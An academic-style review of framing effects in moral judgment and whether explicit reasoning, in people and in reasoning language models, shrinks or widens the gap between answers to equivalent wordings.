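# Does explicit reasoning make moral judgments less sensitive to wording? Evidence from people and reasoning models

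## Framing effects, deliberation and how a remedy is tested

A framing effect is a difference in judgments or choices that comes from the wording of a case while its facts stay the same. The standard example is the unusual disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave to university students in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. The students chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups had the same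 options. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain programme, and 78% of the second group chose the risky one.

The students may have answered too quickly, and more thought might have brought the two groups' answers closer together. More thought might also have given each group better arguments for the answer its wording had already suggested. Which of these happens in people and in language models is an empirical question that is harder to test than it looks.

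Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. When the programmes are described in terms of lives saved, people compare them with 600 deaths, so 200 survivors look like a gain. When they are described in terms of deaths, people compare them with no deaths, so 400 deaths look like a loss. The theory also holds that each further life, whether saved or lost, adds less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain is therefore worth more than a third as much as saving 600, which favours the certain programme. Likewise, 400 certain deaths are more than two thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

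The pattern matters to theorists of rational choice because it violates description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of a choice should get the same answer. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman hold that people should choose the same way under two descriptions if they would recognize on reflection that both describe the same problem, even when they answer without reflecting. One way to satisfy the principle, they write, is to translate every version into a common form, such as deaths out of 600, before evaluating the options. People do not do this spontaneously, and expertise does not seem to change that. When the same two lung cancer treatments were described with survival or mortality figures, experienced physicians showed a framing effect no smaller than that of clinic patients. If deliberation helps, it may do so by prompting people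 to make this translation.

### Which changes of wording count

Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of a problem, which depends only partly on the wording. Later experimenters mostly use "frame" to mean the wording itself, as one of several wordings of a case that are supposed to leave its facts unchanged.

Gain and loss wordings, like those of the disease problem, are the best-studied kind of framing, and they need not involve a gamble. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, describes a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and a lever would send it onto a side-track with one person on it. Respondents agreed more readily with pulling the lever when this was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one, although they knew in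 both cases that five would live and one would die.

A paraphrase is a milder change that alters words or sentence order but not whether outcomes are described as gains or losses. Nobody has a theory of which way a neutral paraphrase should push a verdict, so the shifts it causes, unlike framing effects, have no predictable direction and must be measured differently.

Other changes alter what the respondent has to consider. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, separates equivalent wordings from "emphasis" frames, which highlight one aspect of an issue. A writer can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as a problem of public spending, and a reader may reasonably respond to the two differently because they raise different considerations. Description invariance does not cover such cases, or a trolley problem with fifteen workmen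 instead of five, where the facts have changed. Some critics argue that even the two versions of the disease problem carry different information, a claim debated in a separate literature.

### How far framing moves moral judgments

In the disease problem, people choose between public health programmes, and their preference is only loosely a moral verdict. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, to estimate how strongly gain and loss wordings affect moral judgment in general. Most of the articles used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees one frame, while nineteen used a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees both.

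In the between-subjects experiments, the pooled effect was d = 0.50 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.57). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. For yes-or-no answers near an even split, a d of 0.50 is a gap of roughly 20 percentage points. The within-subjects experiments gave d = 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89), but this d uses a different standard deviation, so the higher value does not show that framing has a stronger effect when people see both versions.

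The estimate of 0.50 is probably too high. Journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, and in this literature small studies reported larger effects than big ones, with results clustered suspiciously around the conventional threshold of significance. Egger's test, which checks whether a study's imprecision is linked to the size of its effect, was clearly positive. McDonald and colleagues then used trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the small ones scatter evenly around the average. It added 93 studies and lowered the estimate to d = 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28), or about 9 percentage points. This correction is rough, since it assumes that unpublished studies account for the whole imbalance, and small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons. An experimenter planning a new study might reasonably expect a gap of between 9 and 20 points, compared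 with 50 in the original result.

It is less clear than the title suggests how much of this evidence concerns moral judgment. Of the 243 effect sizes, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants with different numbers or a different catastrophe, 85% in total. McDonald and colleagues meant to exclude studies in which people only made a choice or stated a preference. That is all people do in the disease problem, though the criteria do admit medical decisions made on someone else's behalf. The original problem also produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than everything else combined (0.46). Only 25 effect sizes came from scenarios with no human lives at risk. Their average, 0.43, did not differ reliably from the 0.51 of the life-and-death scenarios, so the effect is probably not limited to epidemics. But only a small part of the evidence concerns ordinary moral judgments,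 such as those about lying or fairness.

### Deliberation in people and in language models

Deliberation is effortful thinking before an answer. Experimenters cannot observe it directly, so in studies of people the word refers to whatever results from a delay, an instruction to think carefully or a requirement to state one's reasons. Some participants may think about something else during a delay, and others may think hard without being prompted. These experiments therefore compare the effects of more and less encouragement to think.

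The closest equivalent in a language model is text. A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. If a user asks for only a verdict, the model has to reach it in the computation behind the first token or two. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, it computes the verdict from those steps as well, so they can change the verdict. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

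Users can get a chain of thought from an ordinary language model by asking for one. Developers train a reasoning model to produce one before its answer, typically by rewarding chains that end in the right answer to mathematics or programming problems. Moral cases rarely have an answer key, so how far the skill carries over to them is an open question. Many current models also have a thinking mode, a setting that turns explicit reasoning on or off. The number of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up the model's reasoning, is a rough measure of how much it deliberated.

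Turning thinking mode on and off in one model allows a cleaner comparison than using two separate models, which usually also differ in size, data and other training. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) makes this comparison for five model families, with three answers per scenario in each mode. Turning thinking on changed the majority verdict in 9% of scenarios for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but in only 1% for the Claude and Gemini models. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model evenly split on a case will give opposite majorities in the two modes half the time. These rates also measure how often reasoning changes a verdict, not whether the verdict still depends on the wording. Reasoning could move a model from "wrong" to "permissible" under every wording of one case and leave the framing effect on another unchanged.

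Models have a large advantage as subjects because an experimenter can present both frames in separate conversations, with no memory passing between them, and repeat this as often as the budget allows. But a hundred answers from one model to one case all come from a single respondent, so they provide a precise estimate of how that model responds to that case and little information about other cases.

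### The framing gap

The basic measurement is the framing gap:

G = P(answer | frame 1) − P(answer | frame 2)

G is the share of people who give a particular answer under one frame minus the share who give it under the other. In the original disease problem, 72% chose the certain programme under one frame and 22% under the other, so G is 50 percentage points.

The difference in responses between two frames equals the share of respondents whose answer depends on the wording only if everyone whom the frame affects moves in the same direction. The economists Goldin and Reck (2018) call this condition frame monotonicity in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. Demaree-Cotton reasons that if 90% call an action right under one frame and 20% under the other, there is a 70% chance that a randomly chosen respondent would have answered differently under the other frame. McDonald and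 colleagues reject this inference, which holds only under frame monotonicity.

Suppose instead that a few people would choose the certain programme only when the outcomes are described in terms of deaths. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. Let b be their share, and let a be the share of people who would choose the certain programme only in the lives-saved version. The share of people whose answer depends on the wording is a + b, but the gap is a − b because the defiers cancel out some of the others. The size of the gap is therefore a lower bound on the share of people whom the wording affects.

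There is also an upper bound on b. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives limits for a closely related problem, how many people a new policy harms when experimenters see each person only with it or only without it. Applied to the disease problem, its formula caps b at 22%, the share who chose the certain programme when they read about deaths, because that is smaller than the 28% who chose the risky one when they read about lives saved. The share of people whose answer depended on the wording therefore lies between 50% and 94%, leaving aside sampling error. The experiment cannot narrow this range without more information about the respondents. Kallus also gives a simple case, two independent coin flips per person, in which the average effect is zero although a quarter of people do worse under the change and another quarter do better. Similarly, the framing gap could be zero even if half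 of respondents changed their answer with the wording.

Kühberger offers another reading of the classic experiment, in which about 75% of participants showed the effect because roughly that share chose the option their frame favoured. This figure includes people who would have chosen the certain programme under either wording and happened to receive the version that favours it. With no framing effect, it would be 50%. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) uses the same coding under the name "frame-consistent choice". When the groups are equal in size, the average share of such choices is 50% plus half the gap between the frames, so a rate of 60% means a gap of 20 points.

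Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects. Within-subjects designs show each person both frames and record who switches, but participants who remember the first version may repeat their earlier answer to be consistent. Others change their answers even when the wording stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about the same life-and-death dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, changing only the characters' names. Between the two sessions, 10% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale in the footbridge dilemma, and 16% and 20% did in two others. If a study finds that 20% of people switch between frames a week apart, framing may therefore account for very little of the switching.

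### The effect of a remedy

To test deliberation as a remedy, an experimenter needs four cells: each frame without deliberation and each frame with it. The effect of the remedy is

R = G without deliberation − G with deliberation

and a positive R means that the gap shrank. R is a difference between two differences, and it inherits the sampling error of all four cells. Take 100 answers in each cell and rates near one half. The variance of each proportion is 0.25/100, or 0.0025. Four of them add up to 0.01, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points and a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20. An experiment of this size that sees the gap fall from 30 points to 15 has not ruled out that deliberation did nothing, or that it removed the gap entirely.

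Small experiments make it easy to wrongly conclude that deliberation eliminated the framing effect. With 100 answers per cell, each gap has an interval of about plus or minus 14 points, so a gap of 18 points without deliberation is statistically significant and a gap of 10 with deliberation is not. But R, the difference between the two gaps, is 8 points, plus or minus 20, which is too uncertain to show that deliberation reduced the effect at all.

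Detecting a 10-point reduction at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of success, takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 785

answers per cell, more than 3,100 altogether. That would be enough to catch a remedy that halves a 20-point gap. If the true gap is nearer 10 points, as the corrected meta-analysis suggests, halving it means a reduction of 5 points, and the requirement goes up fourfold. The experiments that McDonald and colleagues pooled had an average of about 178 participants per effect size. A failure to find that deliberation helps, in a study of that scale, is weak evidence that it does not.

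A smaller gap also doesn't prove that people reasoned better. Suppose a tedious justification task led 40% of participants to stop paying attention and pick an option at random, while the rest answered as the students did in 1981. The certain programme would then get 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 50 = 63% under one frame and 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 50 = 33% under the other. The gap would fall from 50 points to 30 even though nobody's reasoning had improved. In general, if a share r of respondents answer at random, the gap shrinks to (1 − r) times its former size. A question with an obviously superior option can reveal random answering. When Tversky and Kahneman offered two gambles, one of them plainly better, all 86 respondents chose it. If 40% had answered at random, about a fifth of all respondents would have chosen the worse gamble.

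A framing gap can also close because everyone settles on the same answer, good or bad. Someone who always picks the certain programme has no framing gap. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model that became more decisive after training for consistency in moral argument. When the two parties to a conflict each told the story in turn, the model sided with whoever was telling it almost as often as before training (44.0%, down from 45.3%). It also accepted the slant of users' own accounts more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). That slant comes from emphasis and suggestion, so the result should be considered separately from those on equivalent wordings, but it is still a reason not to treat consistency as a measure of moral quality.

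Finally, R depends on whether the gap is signed or absolute. A signed gap is positive when responses follow the usual pattern of caution about gains and risk-taking about losses, and negative when the pattern reverses. McDonald and colleagues scored their effect sizes this way. An absolute gap records only size. If deliberation turned a gap of +20 points into one of −20, the signed formula would show a 40-point improvement, even though the wording mattered just as much as before. Signed gaps can also cancel when researchers average across cases. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports an example from Jev, an AI decision model that attaches probabilities to options. In the original version of a framing task, the loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points. In an edited version, it lowered that probability by 11 points. The signed average of the two is 12 points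 and the absolute average is 22. All 1,000 responses to the edited version favoured the certain option under both frames, so a gap computed from choices alone would have been zero.

Theory predicts a direction for gain and loss wordings, so the signed gap is the natural measure, provided the absolute gap is reported beside it. For paraphrases only the absolute gap makes sense, but it is biased upward because chance differences never cancel. With 100 answers per wording near an even split, two wordings that have no effect will differ by between 5 and 6 points on average. If a model's answers become more uniform when it reasons, this chance gap shrinks even if the wording never influenced the answers. Giving the model the identical wording twice with reasoning and twice without shows how much of the gap is noise in each case.

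## The view that reasoning corrects answers driven by wording

On the most hopeful view of deliberation, framing effects are mistakes people make by answering too soon. This view draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, his Nobel Prize lecture, calls them System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes because they doubt that each kind belongs to a single system in the brain. They define Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thought, which requires people to entertain a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Type 2 thinking is usually slow, but slowness is not part of their definition.

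On both accounts, fast thinking supplies a default answer, which slow thinking may then change. Evans and Stanovich argue that working memory is too limited for people to check every default, so most go unchecked.

On this view, the wording of a framing problem prompts a quick answer. The thinker then notices a reason to doubt it, restates the problem in a form that does not depend on the wording, and replaces the quick answer with one based on the restatement. Kahneman traces the quick answer in the disease problem to the extra weight people give to certainty, which makes saving people for certain especially attractive and certain deaths especially repellent. According to Stanovich's *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, a successful correction requires people to detect that their first answer needs checking, to be able to override it, and to have the "mindware" (learned rules and strategies)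 to work out a better one.

Some evidence for such corrections comes from logic problems. In experiments that Evans and Stanovich summarize, people accepted an invalid argument 71% of the time when its conclusion was believable (some addictive things are not cigarettes), but accepted an argument of the same form only 10% of the time when its conclusion was absurd (some millionaires are not rich people). Time pressure and a competing memory task both made people rely more on believability and less on logic. If these burdens had only made people guess more, both influences would have weakened.

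### Restating the disease problem

A logic problem has a correct answer for the thinker to find. In the disease problem, restatement achieves something more limited. Subtracting the survivors from 600 gives the deaths, and subtracting the deaths gives the survivors, so both versions lead to the same table:

| Programme | Probability | Survivors | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 200 | 400 |
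| Risky, good outcome | 1/3 | 600 | 0 |
| Risky, bad outcome | 2/3 | 0 | 600 |

The risky programme's expected number of survivors is 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200, and its expected number of deaths is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 600 = 400. These equal the certain programme's figures if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 survive and the other 400 die.

Anyone who chooses by a fixed rule, using only the table, will give both versions the same answer, but different rules can favour different programmes. Let v(n) be the value of n survivors, with v(0) = 0. The certain programme is better if v(200) is more than a third of v(600), and the risky one is better if it is less. Someone who most wants to avoid losing everyone may therefore prefer the certain programme, while someone who puts special weight on sparing everyone may prefer the risky one. Someone who counts only expected survivors will be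 indifferent.

A common form can remove the framing gap without being neutral. A person who always translated the problem into deaths, and then reacted as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did to the deaths version, would choose the risky programme every time, while a person who always translated it into lives saved would choose the certain one. Neither would show a framing gap, but the form each used would have decided their answer. A table showing both deaths and lives saved reduces this danger, although a reader can still pay more attention to one column.

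Moral cases without numbers are harder to restate neutrally. Both wordings of Demaree-Cotton's trolley problem reduce to "five live and one dies", but a person who thinks killing is worse than letting die will object that this omits an important difference. Her respondents also knew the outcome under either wording and still answered differently. The restatement therefore supports the view more strongly for choices between numerical gains and losses than for verdicts about lying or fairness, where people may disagree about what a neutral description would contain.

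### Why people rarely notice the frame

Kahneman describes a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, and half of a group of Princeton students gave a wrong answer. Anyone who checks the 10-cent answer will find that it is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10.

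A person who chooses the certain programme contradicts nothing in the version they have read. The inconsistency appears only when the two versions are compared, and in a between-subjects experiment each person sees only one. Kahneman concludes that thoughtful people have no advantage in such experiments, because nothing prompts them to think further. This would explain why, according to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, framing effects are largely independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs. According to evidence cited by Evans and Stanovich, people also spend less time reconsidering a first answer when they feel sure of it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy.

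Stanovich's best reply is that a habit can work even when people don't notice the frame. In *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?*, an essay for Big Questions Online, he attributes framing effects to people's tendency to accept problems as given instead of building alternative models of the situation. Answering a reader, he recommends considering all the possible states of the world before choosing, and practising the phrase "think of the opposite". He thinks both habits take little mental effort and the second is probably easy to learn. Someone who routinely asks what happens to the other 400 people would fill in the table without suspecting a frame. However, he lists overconfidence and hindsight bias among the errors that "think of the opposite" helps with, but not framing.

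People who do notice a problem can still go wrong. They may be unable to do the arithmetic needed for the restatement, or they may apply a false rule. They may also adjust their first answer instead of replacing it. Kahneman expects such adjustments to be too small because the first impression acts as an anchor.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on noticing. Let q be the share of people who complete the correction, and s the share of those people who then choose the certain programme. Suppose everyone else answers as the students did in 1981. The certain programme gets

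0.72(1 − q) + sq

under the lives-saved wording and

0.22(1 − q) + sq

under the deaths wording, so the gap is 50(1 − q) percentage points. If 20% of people notice a reason for doubt, 80% of those restate the problem correctly and 80% of those replace their answer, q is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. The gap falls only to 44 points. Making everyone perfect at restating and replacing would bring it to 40 points, while getting everyone to notice would bring it to 18.

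### Considered judgments as evidence in philosophy

Some philosophers defend a related view about judgments of imagined cases, which philosophers often use to test theories. Experimental philosophers survey the public about such cases, and some argue that these judgments are poor evidence because they vary with wording and respondents' backgrounds. Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, replies that surveys collect "surface intuitions", while philosophers appeal to "robust" ones. Robust intuitions are the answers people would give if they were competent with the concept, made no performance errors, and responded to what the words mean rather than to what a speaker might imply by them.

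Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, also holds that a person responding to a thought experiment should answer only from competence with the concepts involved. They may answer yes or no, or say that the case gives too little information or rests on a false presupposition. The disease problem, by contrast, offers only a choice between two programmes.

In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) call this reply the reflection defence and criticize it. The defence is that judgments about cases are philosophically relevant only if they result from careful reflection, and experimental studies do not examine such judgments, so the studies' findings are not philosophically relevant. The conclusion follows from the premises, but careful judgments might depend on wording just as much. The defence protects philosophers' use of cases only if reflection changes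 people's answers and improves them.

Whether an experiment can test this depends on what counts as reflection. If reflection means only attention and effort, the defence makes much the same prediction as dual-process theory, and Kneer and colleagues' attempts to induce more careful thinking did not change judgments. Kauppinen means something more demanding, a dialogue in which the philosopher varies the examples, draws out implications and offers alternative interpretations. This could succeed where solitary effort fails, because a questioner who rewords the case gives the respondent a reason to doubt the first answer. Kneer and colleagues object that the more demanding the definition, the less likely it is that philosophers' own judgments meet it. They also object to settling the matter by defining reflection so that surveys can only find unreflective judgments.

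The defence also applies to fewer moral questions than it may seem to. Kauppinen's main example is whether someone can sincerely make a moral judgment without any motivation to act on it, which is a question about the concept of moral judgment. Competence with concepts may settle that question, but it is less clear that it could settle whether to save 200 people for certain or gamble on saving 600.

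### Why the view extends to language models

A language model can write out the restatement in its chain of thought, listing the survivors and deaths under each programme before it reaches a verdict. Training on mathematics gives some reason to expect this. Rephrasing a word problem doesn't change its answer, so a model that extracts the quantities before calculating should earn more reward than one that reacts to the phrasing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that conversational models were sensitive to whether monetary choices were worded as gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. They point to mathematical training as a key difference between the two groups.

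There is also evidence that models answer more consistently once a problem is in a standard form. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that gain and loss wordings produced different recommendations 34.20% of the time, which fell to 6.68% when the way probabilities were expressed was standardized. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), framing effects disappeared when the scenarios became pure mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 both expressed indifference between the options in 100% of cases, as would someone who compared only the expected values in the disease table. Since GPT-4o, a conversational model, did as well as o3 once the problem was mathematical, the advantage of reasoning models may be mainly that they can restate problems without help.

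A model still needs something to trigger that restatement, and a moral question may not provide it. With the disease problem, memory could be the trigger. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such well-known problems may appear in training data. A model that recognizes the problem could discount its wording before it starts to reason, so consistent answers to it would be weak evidence about how the model handles a newly written moral case.

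### Predictions

The view's central prediction is that the framing gap shrinks as people deliberate more, which LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) call "more thought less framing" in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*. Its supporters expect smaller gaps among people who enjoy effortful thinking and among people who have to justify their choices, perhaps because giving reasons brings a second reference point to mind. Opponents compare frames to visual illusions, which extra thought does not dispel. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that more thought made people more consistent only when they saw both versions, which fits Kahneman's point about the missing prompt.

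Time pressure should widen the gap, because it leaves less time to correct the quick answer. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* reports larger framing effects under time pressure in choices between gambles. The paper contrasts this prediction with earlier research suggesting that framing effects grow during deliberation.

The view also predicts that answers under the two frames will converge. In the calculation above, both rates approach s as more people complete the correction. The theory doesn't specify s, so convergence on the certain programme would support it as much as convergence on the risky one. If s is 50%, the results look exactly like random answering, which an experimenter has to rule out separately.

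A defender could explain away any failure of these predictions by claiming that nobody noticed the frame. Kahneman argues that the account is not circular, because psychologists know independently which conditions bring a rule to mind. His reply implies the more precise prediction that deliberation should reduce the gap most when the task gives people a reason to restate the problem, for example by showing them both wordings or asking them to count deaths as well as survivors. Evans and Stanovich report a similar pattern in logic problems, where people of higher ability resisted believable but invalid conclusions only when they were told to reason logically.

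## The view that reasoning defends the answer the wording suggested

On the opposing view, wording still prompts a quick answer, but people then use reasoning mostly to find support for that answer rather than to check it. Psychologists call this post hoc reasoning. AI researchers use the same term for a chain of thought that a model writes when its answer is already fixed. If reasoning usually works this way, asking people to think harder or explain themselves may leave the framing gap unchanged, or even widen it.

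### Verdicts that come before reasons

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, describes a brother and sister who decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately call it wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional harm, although the story rules out both, and many eventually admit they cannot explain their verdict. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

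Haidt explains this with the social intuitionist model, which builds on dual-process theory. Fast thinking produces a moral intuition, a judgment that appears suddenly in consciousness along with a feeling of approval or disapproval. This intuition normally determines the verdict, and slow reasoning follows when somebody needs a justification. Haidt compares the reasoner to a lawyer building a case. Verdicts can still change, but mostly through other people, whose arguments trigger new intuitions and whose opinions have influence even without arguments.

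Haidt allows two exceptions, which he thinks are rare. People may reach a verdict by logic alone, mainly when their first intuition is weak and they have spare mental capacity. They may also imagine the situation from someone else's position and feel a competing intuition. A person who has read that 200 people will be saved might picture one of the other 400 and react differently. Haidt offers the model as a plausible alternative to rationalist theories, not an established fact, because much of his evidence comes from outside moral judgment.

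Later work on dumbfounding gives the model mixed support. *Just wrong?*, a study of non-Western samples, recorded people's verdicts before and after a challenge. In twelve of thirteen comparisons, the share who called the act wrong changed by less than five percentage points, and in the other it fell from 30% to 19%. These totals would not show whether people had changed their minds in opposite directions. A stable verdict also doesn't show that people lack reasons for it. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* found that participants tended not to believe the story's stipulation that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. Fine argues in *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* that some automatic judgments come from earlier reasoning that has become habitual.

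### Why solitary reasoning would favour one side

Haidt describes reasoning as one-sided, and Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, try to explain why it would be. In their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved mainly to let people exchange arguments. Speakers use it to persuade listeners who won't take their word for something, and listeners use it to avoid being misled. People should therefore be biased when they produce arguments, because speakers benefit from finding support for their own side. They should be more objective when they evaluate arguments, because listeners who want the truth benefit from telling good arguments from bad ones. When people disagree but want the right answer, each person's bias does little damage because the others test the arguments, a check that is missing when someone thinks alone.

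Koriat and colleagues' 1980 experiment, which Mercier and Sperber describe, suggests that asking people to support their answers may add little. Participants answered general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Those who then had to give reasons for their answers were as overconfident as a control group that gave no reasons, while those who had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident. Apparently people already think of supporting reasons without being asked.

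Skill at reasoning may not help either. Mercier and Sperber cite research in which arguments against people's political views made those views more extreme, especially among the most knowledgeable participants, who could find more counterarguments.

Their clearest moral example is a 2008 experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno. Participants could assign themselves a short, fun task and leave a long, hard one to somebody else, or let a computer decide. Those who took the easy task rated their decision as fairer than people left with the hard task did. The difference disappeared when participants made the ratings under cognitive load, which left them little capacity to reason. Reasoning seems to have changed the verdict by giving people excuses. But these participants had a selfish choice to excuse, whereas a person who reads the disease problem has nothing to gain from either programme. A theory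 of framing therefore needs another reason why deliberation would favour the answer the wording suggested.

### Reasons that come with the wording

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue in *Reason-based choice* that people often settle a difficult decision by looking for reasons and taking the option they can best justify. People can come to favor an option this way without wanting it beforehand, if reasons for it are easier to find than reasons for the other.

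An experiment with beer shows how this can go wrong. Beer A was cheaper and beer B was better, and when people compared only these two, some chose A and others chose B. Other participants also saw beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy C, and it is no evidence of whether B is worth more than A. But it gives people an argument for B, which is clearly better than C, and more people chose B. Simonson, who ran the experiment, found that such effects tended to be stronger when people expected to justify their choice to others.

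That result concerns shopping, but *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later* recounts a case closer to morality from Shafir's 1993 experiments. Participants decided a custody dispute between an unremarkable parent and one with more pronounced good and bad points. Most chose the second parent both when asked which parent to award custody and when asked which to deny it. Shafir's explanation is that people look for merits when asked to award custody and for faults when asked to deny it. But when Chandrashekar and colleagues closely repeated the experiments in 2021, they did not find the pattern consistently, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence.

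The same mechanism could operate in the disease problem. A sincere person who has read the lives-saved version might argue as follows:

> The first programme guarantees that 200 people live. If I choose the second, I am staking those 200 lives on a gamble that will probably fail, and if it fails, everyone dies. It isn't my place to bet with lives that I could definitely save. I choose the first programme.

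The same person, after reading the deaths version, might argue:

> The first programme means accepting that 400 people will die. I can't accept that while there is still a chance that nobody will die. The second programme may fail, but it doesn't give up on anyone in advance. I choose the second programme.

Neither argument contains a factual error, and many people would accept both principles, that one shouldn't gamble with lives and that one shouldn't abandon people who might be saved. Both principles apply to both versions because the outcomes are the same, but the wording changes how easily each consideration comes to mind. A reader of the first version sees the 200 survivors mentioned but has to subtract to find the 400 deaths. If asked for reasons, this reader will probably write about the survivors.

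The order in which people think of reasons may also matter. In *Query theory*, a commentary on Mercier and Sperber, Weber and Johnson propose that people find out what they want by arguing with themselves. In their theory, looking for support for one option first makes support for the other harder to recall. Wording that determines which programme people argue for first could therefore influence the rest of the argument.

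A simple model shows when a demand for reasons would widen the gap. Let a person's leaning towards the certain programme be

L = b + w × d

where b is their first reaction, d is the number of reasons they have thought of for the certain programme minus the number for the risky one, and w is how much each reason counts. Suppose that the lives-saved wording brings to mind three reasons for the certain programme and one for the risky programme, while the deaths wording does the reverse. Then d is +2 under one wording and −2 under the other, and the reasons push the two leanings 4w apart. A justification requirement that doubles w, and changes nothing else, pushes them 8w apart. If it also leads people to think of all the reasons on both sides, d is 0 under both wordings, and only the difference in first reactions remains.

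Much of the disagreement with the corrective view is about which of these effects is larger. Supporters of that view expect deliberation to broaden the search for reasons, but under reason-based choice, deliberation may only give more weight to the reasons people already have. If w doubles, the search must cut the difference in d by more than half to narrow the gap.

The two theories of rationalization also disagree about weak intuitions. Haidt thinks private reasoning is most likely to override an intuition when the intuition is weak. Mercier and Sperber think that people with weak intuitions choose whatever they can most easily defend, so the wording would have the most influence in those cases. They cite *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) as evidence that people who reason more show larger framing effects. But the paper also found that extra effort did not increase the effect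 when cues in the context left people with less to work out for themselves.

### Three claims about rationalization

People who call moral reasoning a rationalization may mean that it has no effect on the verdict, that it strengthens the frame's pull, or that it changes only the principle people cite. These claims predict different results when an experimenter compares people who must give reasons with people who need not:

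| Claim | Framing gap when people give reasons | Principles people endorse afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning has no effect on the verdict | Unchanged (R = 0) | No prediction |
| Reasoning strengthens the frame's pull | Wider (R below 0) | No firm prediction |
| Reasoning changes only the stated principle | Unchanged (R = 0) | Differ more between frames |

An unchanged gap gives only limited support to the claim that reasoning has no effect, because corrections by some people could cancel out entrenchment in others. There is also some evidence that reflecting on reasons alters moral verdicts. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The study doesn't show how reflection affects the framing gap.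 Greater sensitivity to norms might narrow the gap if both wordings brought the same norm to mind, but widen it if each brought a different one to mind, as in the two arguments above.

The claim that reasoning strengthens the effect of wording is the boldest, because it predicts that the proposed remedy will make the problem worse. Simonson's result supports it only by analogy, since adding a beer to the options changes the choice itself rather than its wording. Direct evidence would have to show that the gap between answers to different wordings grows when people give reasons.

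An experimenter could test whether reasoning changes only the stated principle by asking everyone the same question after the disease problem, such as whether it is wrong to gamble with lives that one could save for certain. If this claim is right, people who had read about lives saved would say yes more often than people who had read about deaths, and the difference would be larger among those who had given reasons. Similarly, philosophers' endorsement of general principles can depend on the order in which they have just judged particular cases.

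Research shows that the principles people cite to justify a moral judgment can differ from those that guided it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) examined three principles that guided people's judgments of harm: harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect, and harm involving physical contact is worse than harm without it. People generally cited action and contact when they explained their judgments, but not intention. People can also cite a principle that did not guide their judgment. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes studies in which both supporters and opponents of decriminalizing sex work said that harm was highly important to their position. How much they cared about harm in general did not predict their attitudes, but their concern for fairness and purity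 did.

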